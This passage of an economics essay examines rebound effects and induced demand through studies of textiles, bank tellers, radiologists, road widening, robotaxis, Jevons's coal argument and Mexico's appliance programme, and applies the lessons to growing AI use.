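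The calculation is simplest if the values follow an exponential distribution, one of several for which Bessen proves the result. The elasticity then equals the price divided by the average value of a use. If the price starts at three times that average, the elasticity is 3. As better technology lowers the price to the average, employment grows to about two and a half times its initial level. If further improvements then cut the price by another nine tenths, employment drops by three quarters.

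Bessen fitted a similar model to two centuries of American data and obtained these rough elasticities:

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

During the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the mills needed far more workers. The broadwoven textile industry had over 300,000 production workers in 1958 but 16,000 by 2011. Some of the jobs were lost to foreign competition, especially after the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline in manufacturing jobs since the 1950s to technology and changing demand.

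The model fits the history closely, but a flexible curve usually fits a long, smooth trend. Its most useful lesson for AI is that an elasticity measured early may not last. Demand for tokens, for which a16z gives an elasticity of 1.5, could keep growing for a century or soon level off once people have all they want.

Bank tellers are Bessen's best-known case, from his 2015 book *Learning by Doing*. Cash machines cut the number of tellers in an average American urban branch from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. That made branches cheaper to run. Banks opened 43% more of them in urban areas, and teller jobs did not collapse. On those figures alone, the new branches would have replaced most of the lost jobs, but not quite all. States and Congress were also loosening limits on where banks could open branches, so cash machines do not account for all of the expansion.

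Tellers kept their jobs when a machine took over one of their tasks, but many of those jobs disappeared later, as customers began to bank by phone and banks closed branches. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 600,000 teller jobs in 2008 and about 350,000 in 2023. Textile jobs, by contrast, declined because people had enough cloth. Bessen's model assumes that no close substitute becomes much cheaper, and a banking app is a very close substitute for a visit to a branch.

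Radiologists have done much better. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because AI would do better than them within five years, though he said it might take ten. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had been talking only about reading images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Deena Mousa reported in Works in Progress the same year that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025 and that radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015.

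These figures refute the advice to stop training radiologists, but they are weak evidence that cheaper scan reading increases demand for scans. Ageing patients need more scans whatever the software costs. Radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, and a doctor normally has to sign the report, so AI may have saved little of their time so far. If so, A has hardly changed, and the growth in jobs is almost no evidence about e.

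Bessen limits his conclusions to ten or twenty years and to partial automation. Of 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, he finds only one, elevator operator, that disappeared largely because of automation. But he wrote before ChatGPT and relied partly on AI's poor performance at many tasks at the time. If AI can do a whole job, extra demand for the service no longer increases demand for workers.

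### Why use might grow slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor set out the opposite view of demand in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed society profoundly over decades. They separate inventing a method, making products, a person or firm deciding to use them, and their spread through society into stages, each with its own speed limit. Developers can release a product to everyone overnight, but it won't make much difference until people change their habits and organisations change their structure.

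Electricity is their main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station opened, electric motors did little for productivity, because factory owners had put them into buildings laid out for steam engines. The large gains came after owners redesigned the factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use came to only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In September 2025, they added in their newsletter that, almost a year after the release of "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day.

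Those figures are now old, and the last one also shows how fast use can change. Narayanan and Kapoor report that use of thinking models rose dramatically after OpenAI's GPT-5 began to choose automatically when to think. A change in a default setting can therefore increase the computing behind millions of answers without users learning a new habit, and long before they have reorganised their work.

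This helps reconcile their view with that of the investors. According to a16z, weekly token use on OpenRouter grew about nineteenfold in roughly a year. AI could still have filled only a small share of the working day, because models that think at length and software agents that call other models use many tokens for each human request. Electricity demand depends on the number of tokens, while changes in how people work depend more on hours of use. Slow diffusion is therefore a reason to expect gradual effects on offices and professions, but a much weaker reason to expect gradual growth in electricity demand.

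### Limits of time, money and appetite

Users have to spend time writing requests and reading answers, which limits how much a lower price can increase use. Suppose a task takes ten minutes of a user's attention and carries a fee worth another ten minutes. Even if the fee falls to zero, the combined cost in time and money only halves. With an elasticity of 1.5, use grows at most 2.8 times. Alfawzan and Gasim acknowledge that the usual definition of rebound for driving leaves out the driver's time, which a more efficient engine does not reduce.

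This limit weakens when agents ask and read on the user's behalf, and a16z expects agents to find most of the new uses. The limit also protects the user's time but not the caseworker's.

Budgets also limit spending on AI, though the limit may be distant. If someone spends 1% of their income on AI and the elasticity stays at 1.5, every tenfold fall in price roughly triples their spending, so AI would take their whole income after four such falls. At Altman's rate of one fall a year, that would take only four years, so the elasticity would have to drop towards 1 well before then. Use could still keep growing, because at an elasticity of exactly 1, every tenfold fall in price raises use tenfold and leaves spending unchanged.

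Satiation limits use, as it did with cloth, but only after Americans were using a hundred times as much cotton. A public office with room for 10% more letters will cope only if demand levels off before it exceeds that capacity.

### Whether institutions keep up

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI can cause harm even if its effects are gradual. They list job losses in particular occupations, rising inequality, weaker trust and less reliable information among the likely results, and rank such risks above catastrophic ones if AI is a normal technology. They think these risks are unlikely to be existential, which conflicts with Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating harm. They propose building resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks and adapt, through measures such as early warning systems, more technical expertise in government and support for a free press.

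Slow diffusion helps only if institutions have time to adjust, which depends on who adopts the technology. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool can test it, retrain its staff and delay the launch, so its caution slows both the use and the harm. An MP's office can't control when its constituents start using chatbots, and they can all do so while the office still works as it did in 2020. In this case, the speed limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe apply mostly to the office and hardly at all to the people adding to its workload.

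Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples support the same conclusion. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising are plain. People use chatbots for help with complicated tax and welfare rules, while governments, worried about mistakes, have been much slower to offer it. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that regulators were slow to act on social media, partly because it was hard to prove what the platforms had caused.

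Institutions sometimes adapt well. After the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated high-speed trading is thought to have played a part, new curbs on American share trading included circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. That harm was sudden and easy to see. A queue that grows by a few letters a week is less likely to prompt a response.

Even modest, temporary growth in demand can do damage if adaptation is slow. The office described earlier can answer 100 letters a week and receives 90. Suppose the number it receives grows by 30% a year until it has doubled, then stays level. If the office expands its capacity by 10% a year, it falls behind in the first year and does not catch up with the weekly flow until the seventh, by which time about 7,000 letters are waiting. If it expands by 20% a year, the backlog peaks at fewer than 800 letters and is gone by the end of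 the fourth year.

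## Whether new roads fill with traffic

An office that hires quickly enough can clear its backlog, unless faster replies encourage more people to write. There is little data on this for MPs' offices but a lot for roads, because governments have spent decades widening highways to relieve congestion and counting the vehicles afterwards.

### How drivers return to a widened road

The standard explanation comes from *The Law of Peak-Hour Expressway Congestion* (1962), by the economist Anthony Downs. The law, as summarised in Reason's *Auto Mobility* (1993), is that on urban commuter expressways "peak traffic congestion rises to meet maximum capacity".

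In *Traffic*, a later Brookings policy brief, Downs imagines that an expressway where traffic crawls for at least half an hour every morning doubles its capacity overnight. The next day everyone drives fast, but word spreads. Drivers who used to leave early or late to avoid the jam go back to travelling at rush hour. Others give up their back routes, and some commuters stop taking the train. People keep switching until the expressway is no better than their alternatives, and by then it is about as crowded as before. Downs calls these three shifts triple convergence.

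The same thing happens when road space opens up for another reason. If a third of a city's workers began working from home, the roads would clear for a while, until other people started using them. Downs makes an exception only for tolls and fuel taxes, which make driving more expensive.

In this example, only the former train passengers add to total driving. The rest were already driving at another hour or on another street. A widened road can therefore fill up again with very little induced demand, while the streets around it become quieter. Researchers cannot distinguish new driving from driving that has moved by counting vehicles on that road alone, so they have to measure a whole metropolitan area.

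### Old maps and modern traffic

The best-known study to do this is Duranton and Turner's *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (2011). They used data from 228 American metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003, mainly on interstate highways. The data covered each area's lane kilometres (highway length multiplied by number of lanes) and the total distance vehicles drove on those highways. They wanted to know by what percentage driving rises when lane kilometres rise by 1%.

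This elasticity is measured against road space rather than price, but it can be read in a similar way. Suppose a city adds 10% more lanes. If the elasticity is 0, traffic stays the same and the number of vehicles per lane falls by 9%. If it is 1, traffic also rises by 10% and each lane is as full as before. The city then gets none of the relief it expected, which is a rebound of 100%.

As with Albuquerque's records staff, the difficulty is that governments may add lanes because they expect traffic to grow. If they build to revive declining cities instead, a simple comparison will understate the effect of roads on traffic.

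Duranton and Turner needed differences in road supply that were unrelated to modern demand for driving, so they used three old maps. The first shows the routes of major exploring expeditions between 1835 and 1850, such as a search for a commercial route from San Antonio to El Paso. The second shows the main railways of 1898, and the third shows a 1947 plan for the interstate highways. Modern highways often follow these routes, partly because explorers looked for easy ground and partly because road builders reused abandoned railways. Cities on several of the old routes therefore tend to have more highway today.

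The calculation first predicts each city's lane kilometres from the old maps, then compares traffic with the predicted lane kilometres instead of the actual ones. Explorers of the West in 1840 could not have known where Americans would want to drive in 1993, so if cities with more predicted lanes also have more traffic, the most likely reason is that roads attract traffic. Economists call a variable used this way an instrument.

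The instruments work only if the comparison holds other things equal. The 1947 plan gave more highway to large cities, which would have more traffic anyway, so Duranton and Turner adjusted for population and, in their preferred version, geography. They also found that the amount of highway planned for a city was related to its size at the time but not to how fast it was growing, which suggests the planners were not anticipating future traffic.

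The simple comparison of cities gave an elasticity of 0.86, changes over time gave 1.00, and the old maps gave 1.03, the figure Duranton and Turner prefer. The last figure is higher than the first, probably because governments tended to build where demand for driving was lower, which would have made the simple comparison understate the effect of roads.

The estimate has a standard error of 0.11, so the data are compatible with anything from about 0.8 to 1.25. Duranton and Turner got 0.75 when they used the explorers' routes alone and 1.10 when they used the 1947 plan alone. The practical conclusion hardly changes between 0.8 and 1.25. With 10% more lanes, the number of vehicles per lane would fall by about 2% at the low end and rise by about 2% at the high end, and neither change would make much difference to a commuter.

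The evidence is weaker for other large urban roads because the old maps don't predict where those roads are. Simple comparisons give elasticities between 0.67 and 0.89.

New lanes also caused only a small part of the growth in American traffic. Between 1983 and 2003, interstate lane kilometres in the average metropolitan area grew by 12%, which at an elasticity of 1.03 would add about 13% to traffic, but traffic more than doubled. Downs mentions several other causes, including a larger population, more cars per person and a 54% fall in the real cost of driving a mile between 1980 and 2000. A congested road that was recently widened would probably have been congested anyway.

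### Where the extra driving came from

Duranton and Turner also tried to trace the traffic that new highways attract. For a 10% increase in interstate lanes, they estimated how much of the extra driving each source could account for:

| Source of extra interstate traffic | Share of the increase |
|---|---|
| Trucks and other commercial driving | 19–29% |
| More driving by households | 9–39% |
| People moving to the area | 5–21% |
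| Traffic diverted from other roads | 0–10% |

The lower figures add up to 33% and the upper ones to 99%, so these sources may account for anywhere from a third of the increase to nearly all of it. The range for households is wide because the travel surveys recorded how far people drove but not on which roads. The low figure for diverted traffic, which surprised Duranton and Turner, means that most of the extra traffic on the interstates had not moved there from other large roads in the same city.

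However, some of the added traffic in a city may have come from other cities. Families that move to a better-connected area bring their driving with them, and trucks that change routes were already driving elsewhere. National traffic may therefore grow by less than the sum of these local increases.

### Tolls and differences between cities

European cities are denser than American ones and have more public transport, so their residents have more alternatives to driving. In *Congestion in highways when tolls and railroads matter*, Garcia-López, Pasidis and Viladecans-Marsal (2021) studied Europe's 545 largest cities between 1985 and 2005. Their main instrument was the Roman road network, which armies and traders used long before anyone commuted by car. They found an elasticity of about 1.2, though the true figure could be 1 or somewhat lower.

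Tolls greatly reduced the extra traffic that new highways brought. About half of the cities had no tolled highways, and 77 had tolls on all their highways. A 1% increase in highways led to 1.9% more traffic in cities without tolls, but only 0.3% more in fully tolled cities. On these estimates, traffic grows enough to fill the new highways only where tolls cover less than 56% of the network.

Downs's account would predict this pattern. A wider road makes trips faster, but drivers still have to pay the toll, so the road draws in fewer people than it would without one. Governments had introduced most of these tolls to pay for building and maintaining the roads, not to control traffic.

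Garcia-López and colleagues urge caution about the toll result because governments may have put tolls on the busiest highways. The estimates are also imprecise. The figure of 1.9 has a standard error of 0.6, and Roman roads are a weak instrument for distinguishing tolled cities from untolled ones. Tolls probably reduce induced traffic, but the evidence doesn't establish that they reduce it sixfold.

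Even when the elasticity averages 1, it can also vary among cities with similar populations and geography. Chang, Indra and Maiti (2020), in *Does building highways reduce traffic congestion?*, reanalysed the American data with a method that gives separate estimates for cities with unusually light or heavy traffic for their population and geography. The elasticity was 1.45 for cities with light traffic by this measure (the 10th percentile), 0.92 for those in the middle and 0.80 for those with heavy traffic (the 90th percentile).

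It may seem surprising that a new lane draws few extra drivers in a very congested city, where many people are presumably waiting for the roads to clear. Chang and colleagues explain this by dividing driving into two kinds. Commuters have to travel however bad the traffic is, while shoppers can stay at home or combine several errands in one trip. In a very congested city, the roads are still slow after a lane is added, so few shoppers decide to make extra trips.

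If they are right, new highways could reduce congestion in the worst-affected cities while leaving the average unchanged, though at an elasticity of 0.80 the reduction would be small. Chang and colleagues also simulated Greater Los Angeles and got a much lower elasticity of 0.32, at which 10% more road space would reduce crowding by about 6%. But in the simulation, new roads can add traffic only by leading residents to travel more, switch to cars or shop in different places. It leaves out newcomers and extra trucks, which on Duranton and Turner's figures could account for up to half of the increase in traffic.

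### What unchanged congestion leaves out

These studies measure how far vehicles travel, but not how fast they go or what the trips are worth, so they don't show that building roads is a waste of money. A city with 10% more lanes and the same congestion carries about 10% more traffic, and the people in those vehicles are going to work, visiting friends or delivering goods. Gibbons and colleagues (2019), whom Chang and colleagues cite, found that better road access in Britain increased the number of firms and jobs and made workers more productive.

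Downs also insists that expansion has benefits. More people can travel at the time they prefer, the worst of the rush hour may be shorter, and other routes may be less crowded. A daily traffic count may not show these benefits.

But if a trip takes as long after the widening as it did before, people who newly make it gain little, because they could have made it before and chose not to. Drivers gain little from an extra kilometre when fuel becomes slightly cheaper for the same reason. The larger gains have to come from something that average journey time doesn't capture, such as a new road to a place that was hard to reach. The cost of construction and the pollution and accidents from extra traffic count against these gains.

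A road may therefore still be worth building if the elasticity is 1, but the most popular reason for building it, that existing drivers will get home sooner, is undermined. Planners who assume that traffic will stay the same will promise time savings that mostly disappear.

### How a wider road can slow everyone down

Widening a road can make every journey longer, even for people who don't use the road, when public transport gets worse as passengers leave. This is called the Downs–Thomson paradox.

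Suppose that 10,000 commuters travel from a suburb to a city every morning. If D of them drive on a road of capacity C, the drive takes

20 + 20D/C minutes.

The other R commuters take the train. More passengers pay for more frequent trains and so reduce the wait, which means that the journey by rail takes

50 − R/400 minutes.

Commuters care only about time, so they switch until both journeys take equally long. With C = 5,000, this happens when 3,333 people drive and 6,667 take the train. Both journeys then take 33.3 minutes (20 + 13.3 by car and 50 − 16.7 by train).

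Now the city widens the road to C = 6,000. On the first morning, the same 3,333 drivers arrive in 31.1 minutes and save about two minutes each. Some train passengers notice and start to drive. The railway loses their fares and runs fewer trains, so the remaining passengers wait longer and have more reason to drive. When 4,500 people are driving, the road takes 35 minutes and the train a little over 36. Both are slower than before the widening, but driving is still faster than the train, so people keep switching until 6,000 drive and 4,000 take the train. Everyone then travels for 40 minutes.

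Each person who switched saved time, given what the others were doing, yet all 10,000 now lose 6.7 minutes every morning. The city had expected to save drivers 2.2 minutes, so the rebound is 400%.

Further widening makes matters worse before it makes them better:

| Road capacity (C) | Drivers | Train passengers | Journey time for those travelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3,333 | 6,667 | 33.3 minutes |
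| 6,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 40 minutes |
| 6,667 | 10,000 | 0 | 50 minutes |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 40 minutes |
| 15,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 33.3 minutes |

At a capacity of 6,667, the last train passenger switches to driving. After that, extra lanes shorten journeys because no one is left to switch. But the city loses its railway and has to build a road three times as large as the original to get back to the journey time it started with.

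The paradox depends on the train service getting worse as passengers switch to driving. If the train took 33.3 minutes however many people used it, widening the road by 20% would increase the number of drivers by 20%, from 3,333 to 4,000, and everyone's trip would still take 33.3 minutes. This would be ordinary induced demand, as described by Downs's law, with an elasticity of 1.

By the same arithmetic, improving the railway looks very worthwhile. If the city leaves the road at 5,000 and makes the train one minute faster however many passengers it carries, some drivers switch, the trains become more frequent, and everybody's journey falls to 30.7 minutes, a saving of more than two and a half minutes.

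The evidence for this from real cities is mixed. Duranton and Turner found that providing more public transport did not affect how much people drove. They measured public transport mainly by the number of large buses in service at peak times. Because cities may buy buses in response to congestion, one of their instruments was the share of the vote for George McGovern, the Democratic candidate, in the 1972 presidential election. Places that voted more heavily for McGovern built up more public transport in the 1970s and kept it. Their explanation for the finding is again triple convergence, in which other drivers take the place of those who switch to the bus. The worked example leaves this out because it has a fixed number of commuters.

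Garcia-López and colleagues, by contrast, found that 1% more railway track reduced highway traffic by about 0.5%. They point out that buses get stuck in the same traffic as cars. Only 11 of the American areas had any light rail in 1984, so the American result is weak evidence about trains. Neither study tested whether widening a road makes public transport worse, which the paradox requires. The example shows that sensible choices can leave everyone worse off, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

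### Automated cars and ride-hailing

A more efficient engine lowers the fuel cost of a trip, and a wider road shortens the time it takes. An automated car reduces the attention a trip requires from the driver. Passengers can work or sleep on the way, and the car can travel empty. If trips become this much easier, people will probably make more of them, however safely the car drives.

*Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment* (Harb, Malik and colleagues, 2022) studied how people might respond to having an automated car by giving 43 households around Sacramento, California, a chauffeur for 60 hours a week, for one or two weeks. The chauffeur drove the family's own car and could run errands alone, as an automated car might. The household still paid for fuel, parking and tolls. The researchers tracked each household's travel during the experiment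 and in the weeks before and after.

The households' vehicles travelled 60% farther with a chauffeur. Nearly half of the increase came from trips with only the chauffeur in the car. On most of these trips, the chauffeur was going to pick someone up or returning home, often because parking was difficult or expensive. Public transport trips fell by 70% and bicycle trips by 38%. An earlier pilot with 13 participants in the San Francisco Bay Area, *Projecting travelers into a world of self-driving vehicles*, also found large increases in driving.

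Much of the new travel was valuable. Retired households drove more than twice as far as before, and older and disabled people said they could now go out at night or make long trips without relying on a timetable. The empty trips are harder to defend, because sending a car home to avoid a parking fee costs its owner only a little fuel, but the car takes up as much road as an occupied one.

The 60% increase can't be applied to a whole city. The participants all owned cars, 88% had a university degree, and they knew the chauffeur would soon be gone. More importantly, 43 households are too few to slow traffic. If everyone in Sacramento tried to drive 60% more, the roads would jam and many people would give up the extra trips, so congestion would keep the final increase below 60%.

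Ride-hailing services such as Uber and Lyft provide evidence from an entire city. To passengers they resemble automated taxis, though they still have human drivers. *Do transportation network companies decrease or increase congestion?* (Erhardt, Roy and colleagues, 2019) compared San Francisco in 2010, when the services barely existed, with 2016, when they made up 15% of vehicle trips within the city. The study combined measured traffic speeds with six weeks of data on the positions of waiting cars, collected from the companies' systems.

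Employment in the city grew by 29% in those years, so traffic would have worsened even without ride-hailing. To estimate by how much, Erhardt and colleagues entered the population, jobs and roads of 2016 into the city's own travel model. The model reflected travel habits from 2010, so its results described 2016 without ride-hailing. In that scenario, vehicles lost 22% more hours to congestion on a weekday than in 2010, compared with 62% more with ride-hailing.

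Ride-hailing added only about 5% to the distance that vehicles drove in San Francisco, yet it made total delay about a third greater than it would have been. The city's streets were already close to capacity, so a few more cars slowed everyone down. Every ten ride-hailing cars on the road replaced only about three other vehicles. Stops added to the delay, because each pickup or drop-off on a major street disrupted the lane by the kerb for more than two minutes.

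The comparison with an imagined city is weak because it counts anything else that changed people's habits between 2010 and 2016 as an effect of ride-hailing. Uber blamed deliveries and tourism for the congestion. Erhardt and colleagues could not rule out growth in deliveries from online shopping, but they found that congestion had grown more than expected on the particular streets, and at the times of day, where ride-hailing was busiest, so another cause would have to follow the same pattern. *TNCs and Congestion* (2018), a report by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, where some of the researchers worked, attributes 51% of the increase in delay to ride-hailing, compared with nearly two thirds on the figures above. New York's city government, however, concluded that ride-hailing had not caused the recent increase in congestion there, because it expected the cars mostly to replace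 yellow taxis.

Driverless taxis now show the same pattern. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that the robotaxi company Waymo completed 1.53 million rides in California in September 2026, its busiest month so far. Its cars carry no passenger for nearly half of the miles they drive there, according to the state regulator's data. *Why, Robot* (Smith, 2026) describes a study that found driverless taxis spend as much time empty as ordinary ones, although their supporters had said they would reduce the total distance driven.

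The effect on traffic depends on what each ride replaces. If a robotaxi replaces an ordinary taxi, little changes. If it replaces a trip in the passenger's own car, the trip takes almost twice as many vehicle miles, because the robotaxi drives empty before and after it. If it replaces a bus ride or a walk, all of its miles are extra. Counts of rides and miles cannot show which of these is most common. Robotaxis provide about 51,000 rides a day in California, a state of 39 million people, which is still too few to have much effect on traffic statewide, though they could matter on the busiest streets of San Francisco.

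Maxwell (2026) reports in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* that Waymo's data indicate its cars are much less likely than human drivers to cause crashes with serious injuries. Maxwell also describes a CNN investigation that found disrupted emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. Better software could fix some of these problems. But even a fleet that never hit anyone would take up road space, which crash rates don't measure.

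City rules can also change how far robotaxis drive. Hubbard's *The Robotaxi Curb Dilemma* (2026) describes how researchers at the University of California's Irvine and Berkeley campuses simulated 1,700 robotaxis serving 68,000 trips a day in San Francisco. When the cars could not wait at the kerb between rides, they drove 564,650 kilometres a day, or about 8.3 kilometres per trip. Letting them wait there reduced the distance but used kerb space that delivery drivers, cyclists and other motorists also want.

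## Whether energy efficiency reduces energy use

New urban highways usually attract enough traffic to bring congestion back to about its previous level. Economists have long debated whether efficiency has a similar effect on fuel use, so that people who get more work out of each tonne of coal end up burning as much as before, or more. Studies of households mostly find that efficiency improvements save energy, though less than engineers expect. Studies of whole economies find much larger rebounds, but on weaker evidence.

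### Coal and iron

In 1865, when many people in Britain worried that the country's cheap coal would run out, Jevons argued in *The Coal Question* that better engines and furnaces would deplete it faster. Some experts had expected them to make it last longer. Monthly Review's *Capitalism and the Curse of Energy Efficiency* quotes his central claim: "It is the very economy of its use which leads to its extensive consumption." Each improvement to the steam engine had reduced the coal needed for a given amount of work, which made steam power affordable for businesses that had done without it.

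Jevons explained the mechanism with a blast furnace. If furnaces need less coal per ton of iron, ironmasters make more profit, and investors build more furnaces. The price of iron falls and people buy more of it. Eventually the additional furnaces burn more coal than the existing ones save.

The book's clearest figures come from Scotland, where the coal needed to make a ton of iron fell by more than two-thirds between 1830 and 1863, but the iron industry's total coal consumption rose tenfold. Iron output must have grown about thirtyfold or more. If cheaper fuel had caused all of that growth, demand for Scottish iron would have been extremely elastic.

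Scottish ironmasters saved coal by blowing heated air into their furnaces, but this also let them smelt a cheap local ore, and railways were creating a huge new market for iron at the same time. Jevons had a convincing mechanism and a striking case, but no estimate of how much coal Scotland would have burned without the better furnaces. The economist John Maynard Keynes later called Jevons's argument about coal "over-strained and exaggerated", according to *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014).

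### When theory predicts backfire

Economists revived the argument in the 1980s, after the oil shocks of the 1970s had made saving energy a government priority. Daniel Khazzoom objected that California's efficiency standards for household appliances did not account for the possibility that people would use appliances more if they cost less to run. Leonard Brookes, who had been chief economist at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, made a broader claim about the whole economy. In 1992 Harry Saunders combined their ideas in the Khazzoom–Brookes postulate, which states that efficiency improvements that make economic sense for individual users raise total energy use.

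*The Khazzoom-Brookes postulate and neoclassical growth* (Saunders, 1992) tested the idea in a standard model of economic growth, in which firms produce output from the cheapest mix of capital, labour and energy. The size of the rebound depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily firms replace one input with another when relative prices change. For example, a vegetable grower who can either heat a greenhouse or rent more land has some scope for substitution, while a smelter that needs a fixed amount of heat for each tonne of metal has very little.

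Suppose that each unit of energy does g times as much work, while the market prices of energy and other inputs stay the same. Firms use more useful energy as it gets cheaper, so the earlier formula for rebound applies here too, with σ in place of the price elasticity. Their fuel use per unit of other inputs changes by the factor

g^(σ − 1)

If an efficiency gain lets firms get 25% more work from each unit of fuel (g = 1.25), the expected fuel saving is 20%. The actual saving depends on how easily firms can substitute fuel for other inputs, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is 0.5, firms save about 11%, so they lose 47% of the expected saving to rebound. When σ is 1, they save nothing. When σ is 1.5, fuel use rises by 12%, which is called backfire.

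Growth adds slightly to the rebound. If σ is exactly 1 and energy accounts for 5% of costs, the same improvement raises output by about 1% even with no extra capital or labour. Energy use rises by the same 1%, so the rebound is about 106%. Backfire therefore follows from assuming that firms can easily substitute energy for other inputs, with σ at 1 or above.

Lemoine (2019), in *General Equilibrium Rebound*, gives the same condition, σ above 1, for the simpler case in which other prices stay fixed. In a real economy, those prices change. If many firms use less fuel, for example, its price may fall, and other users may then buy more.

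The original abstract of Saunders (1992), *The Khazzoom-Brookes Postulate and Neoclassical Growth*, describes the analysis as "by no means proving the postulate" but as making it harder to dismiss. It also reports that more productive workers and machines can increase energy use too, by making the economy larger. Energy use and energy efficiency may therefore have risen together in the past because something other than efficiency was driving the growth.

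### Homes and cars

If energy is the only running cost of a service, the direct rebound from a small efficiency gain roughly equals the price elasticity of demand for that service. Researchers can therefore estimate rebound from how people respond to prices, even when nobody has changed the appliance.

Estimates of the direct rebound in American homes vary with the service. Hausman (1979) found an elasticity of 0.27 for room air conditioners, while Davis (2008) found one near zero for washing clothes. People have little reason to do more laundry when the machine costs less to run, because laundry still takes up their time. Sorrell, Dimitropoulos and Sommerville (2009) reviewed studies of this kind and concluded that the direct rebound for household energy services in rich countries should generally be below 30%.

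Many estimates of the rebound for cars are based on how drivers respond to petrol prices. *The Generalized Jevons Paradox and the Future of Energy* (Oman, Espagne and Fressoz, 2026), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, cites reviews that put the price elasticity of petrol between 0.3 and 0.6. These figures probably overstate the rebound because, when petrol becomes expensive, some people drive less and others buy a car that uses less fuel. Only the change in distance driven shows how much farther people would drive if their cars became more efficient.

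Gillingham and colleagues separate studies of efficiency improvements that cost nothing from studies of particular policies, a distinction many comparisons miss. If a rule makes people pay $200 extra for an efficient appliance, they have $200 less to spend on other things that use energy, so the indirect rebound is smaller. Jevons was writing about improvements that made production cheaper from the start, which leave more money for other spending.

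### Mexico's refrigerators and air conditioners

Mexico provides a large field test. Between 2009 and 2012, the government helped 1.9 million households replace old refrigerators and air conditioners with efficient models, according to *Cash for Coolers* (Davis, Fuchs and Gertler, 2014). Each household had to hand over a working appliance at least ten years old and buy a new one of the same type. Recycling centres dismantled the old appliances so that nobody could keep using or resell them.

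The economists had electricity bills for more than 25 million households. They compared each participant's consumption before and after the replacement with that of a nearby nonparticipating household, usually the next one on the meter reader's route, which had the same weather. When participants replaced a refrigerator, their consumption fell sharply, while their neighbours' consumption hardly changed.

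The savings were far smaller than a World Bank study had predicted. Davis, Fuchs and Gertler's 2012 working paper, also called *Cash for Coolers*, gives these annual figures:

| Appliance | Predicted change | Measured change |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigerator | −481 kWh | −132 kWh |
| Air conditioner | −1,200 kWh | about +80 kWh |

The published version puts the saving from a new refrigerator at 8% of a household's electricity, still about a quarter of the prediction.

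The standard formula gives a rebound of 73% for refrigerators and 107% for air conditioners. The refrigerator figure can't mainly reflect changes in use, because most households leave a refrigerator plugged in all day whatever it costs to run. Davis and colleagues suggest several other reasons for the shortfall in savings. Some of the old refrigerators probably worked badly or not at all, even though the rules required them to work. The new ones were often larger, and each extra cubic foot adds about 10 kWh a year, while an ice dispenser in the door adds about 80 kWh. Nearly 70% of the old refrigerators were only 10 to 14 years old, so they were not the least efficient models.

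Longer use probably explains only part of the increase in electricity use, although people can easily run an air conditioner for longer and the increase came in summer, with almost none in winter. The working paper uses an American industry figure of 750 hours of use a year. Room air conditioners had become about 13% more efficient over ten years, so at that level of use a new one should save about 100 kWh. For electricity use to rise by 80 kWh instead, households would have had to run their air conditioners 26% longer, which implies an elasticity of about 2. At Hausman's estimate of 0.27, they would still have saved about 75 kWh.

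The American estimate may be too low for Mexico. A household that can already afford to keep its home at the ideal temperature won't use much more cooling when it gets cheaper, but one that runs its air conditioner only on the hottest days may use it a lot more. Davis and colleagues don't rule out an elasticity of 2, but they think a combination of causes is more likely. For example, the new air conditioners were also quieter and easier to control.

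A later draft, *The Economics of Household Energy Efficiency* (Davis, Fuchs and Gertler, 2012), separates rebound from the demand for better features, much as Schmitz and colleagues separate two causes of demand for public services. If people run a new air conditioner more because it no longer keeps them awake, the extra use is not rebound, since they would run an equally quiet but inefficient model just as much.

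The calculation also shows that a rebound percentage is only as reliable as the engineering estimate of the saving. The predicted saving of 1,200 kWh is larger than the roughly 800 kWh that an older room air conditioner would use in 750 hours, so the World Bank must have assumed much heavier use or much less efficient machines. If the predicted saving were a more realistic 100 kWh, the same measured increase would give a rebound of 180% instead of 107%. An error in the estimate can therefore look like a change in people's behaviour.

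### Estimates for whole economies

Many researchers use computable general equilibrium models to include effects that electricity bills do not show, such as what households buy with the money they save and what happens to factories, fuel prices and economic growth. The models are simulated economies in which industries buy from each other and prices adjust until supply matches demand. Researchers run a model with and without an efficiency improvement and compare total energy use.

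*Energy Efficiency and Economy-Wide Rebound Effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) reviewed estimates from these models and other methods. It concluded that economy-wide rebound may erode more than half of the savings expected from better energy efficiency. It also found that the models behind global energy scenarios leave out many of the causes of rebound, so energy demand may grow faster than those scenarios suggest.

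The drawback is that the model's builders have to choose its numbers, including σ. In the formula above, increasing σ from 0.5 to 1 raises the rebound from about 50% to 100%. Several models may therefore agree only because their builders made similar assumptions.

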